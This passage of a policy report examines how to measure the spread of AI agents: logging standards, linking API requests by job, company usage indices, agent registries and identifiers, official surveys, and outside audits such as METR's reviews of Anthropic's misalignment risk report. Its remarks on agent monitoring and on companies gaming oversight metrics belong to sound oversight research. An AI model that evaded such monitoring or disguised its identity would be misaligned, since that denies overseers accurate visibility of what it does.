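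The organisational argument would gain support if time horizons kept doubling every few months while median turn length, agents per supervisor and agent-hours outside software stayed on their old trends. A better test would compare organisations with access to the same models, because differences in capability couldn't explain the result. GitHub data allow a rough version of this test. Traces of agents are much more common in newer projects than in established ones, as we would expect if old habits slow adoption, although the sampling probably exaggerates the difference.

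Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance takes expertise, which Anthropic thinks could slow the growth of trust. If growth in agent-hours in those fields sped up within two quarters of each better model's release, organisations would seem to be adapting faster than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

AI companies are organisations too, and they apparently change quickly. Caution at hospitals and banks would do little to slow AI research inside a few laboratories. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations regularly with newer models to get early warning of it.

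### Logs that different products can share

Most of the data on turn length, interventions and automatic starts already passes through the software that runs agents. Analysts lack a common format for it. Claude Code supports OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, but two products can use the same standard and still define a turn differently. To compare products, analysts would need each record to include at least what started the run, which agent is its parent (if any), how long it spent working and waiting, each human intervention, and how the run ended.

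Providers also need a way to link API requests that belong to the same job. Customers could attach the same random number to each request in a job, which would let a provider count the steps without learning who ordered the job. Anthropic calls for companies to work together on privacy-protecting methods like this.

Requests linked by job number reveal more about a customer's business than scattered ones. Approval logs also record how quickly each employee works, so a manager could use them for surveillance. Deleting the job numbers after the software computes quarterly totals would reduce both risks, but nobody could later recheck the totals against the original records.

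Companies may also game any indicator that affects sales or regulation. For example, a company could lower its intervention rate by training agents to ask fewer questions, which might make them less safe. Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action, because such requirements would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents and would bear some of the cost of these rules, but its advice is consistent with its finding that experienced users approve actions less often and interrupt more often.

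### Reports, registries and surveys

Companies' own reports are probably the cheapest source, since the companies already have the logs. Anthropic's usage studies show that a company can publish detailed results without anyone reading individual conversations. Publishing more breakdowns would cost little extra and could fill gaps in the current figures. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but that average doesn't show how many agents they run at once.

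Companies can also stop publishing a figure whenever they like, as Salesforce did with its AI revenue. Committing to a fixed schedule and fixed definitions would prevent that. Analysts can measure a change of pace without knowing the absolute figures, so companies that consider usage figures trade secrets could publish an index instead. If a company set its first quarter to 100 and published 140 and 196 for the next two, it would reveal its growth rate but not how many agents it runs.

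In data from one provider, customers switching suppliers can also look like growth. If many customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's usage would grow faster even if the total number of agents stayed the same. A neutral body could collect figures from each company and publish only the sum, much as statistical offices do with confidential business data.

Agent identifiers would help outsiders count agents. Anthropic's study cites 2024 work by Chan and colleagues on how identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could make AI agents more visible. Some partial identifiers already exist, such as the signatures that some coding agents add to their work on GitHub and the names that some bots give to websites. But users can turn off the signatures, and websites that block agents give people a reason to disguise them. A permanent identifier could also let websites track the person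 behind the agent, though a label with only the product's name would be enough for counting.

Microsoft's agent registry would be far more useful for measuring deployment density if Microsoft also published how many registered agents ran in the past month and their total hours of running time.

Official surveys use large random samples, and the agencies that run them have no product to sell. In 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking businesses about their AI use in a survey it runs every two weeks. However, asking whether a company uses AI doesn't measure how much it uses. Questions about quantity are harder to answer because many managers won't know how many agents their staff run. A statistical office could ask a smaller group of companies to supply counts from their logs.

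Surveys of workers are quicker but depend on people's impressions. The 349 technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 reported that AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. Repeating the question could still reveal a change of pace if people exaggerated by a constant factor, but the exaggeration may vary as enthusiasm for AI rises and falls.

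### What outside auditors can see

An outside auditor can examine data that a company won't publish. METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms vary:

| Subject | What METR examined | The company's rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Risks from agents the companies used internally | Some redaction | No important redactions beyond those the report notes |
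| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Tests over 10 business days, among other evidence | Could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment risks at Anthropic, October | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review | No redactions |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

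The February exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot, but it shows that four competitors are willing to take part in the same assessment. A shared assessment makes the pace of growth easier to measure, because comparing companies helps to distinguish an industry-wide change from one company's new product.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked it entirely but removed nothing, whereas in November it removed most of the best evidence. The most likely reason is that the November assessment used far more confidential data. A lack of redactions is therefore weak evidence of openness, since it may only mean that the auditor saw little worth hiding. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future work to be done under different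 terms.

Even a thorough evaluation may not check whether a company has complied with the relevant policy threshold. In its work on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but specified that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. Someone would have to be explicitly assigned to verify compliance.

A narrower kind of audit could avoid much of the conflict over trade secrets. An auditor would recompute a company's published indicators from its raw logs, check that the definitions hadn't changed, and publish only whether the figures matched. Financial auditors do similar work with company accounts. This kind of audit would not show why growth had changed, but it would make selective reporting much riskier. Auditors would also have to follow later revisions. METR (2026) did this with an earlier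 Anthropic risk report. It published its original and updated reviews, explained the differences, and promised another update if the final report changed in ways that affected its opinion.

The cost seems manageable. METR's assessment at Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of staff time. Doing that at five companies every quarter would take about 550 weeks a year, or about a dozen full-time people. Finding people with the right expertise may be harder than paying them, because AI companies want to hire the same researchers.
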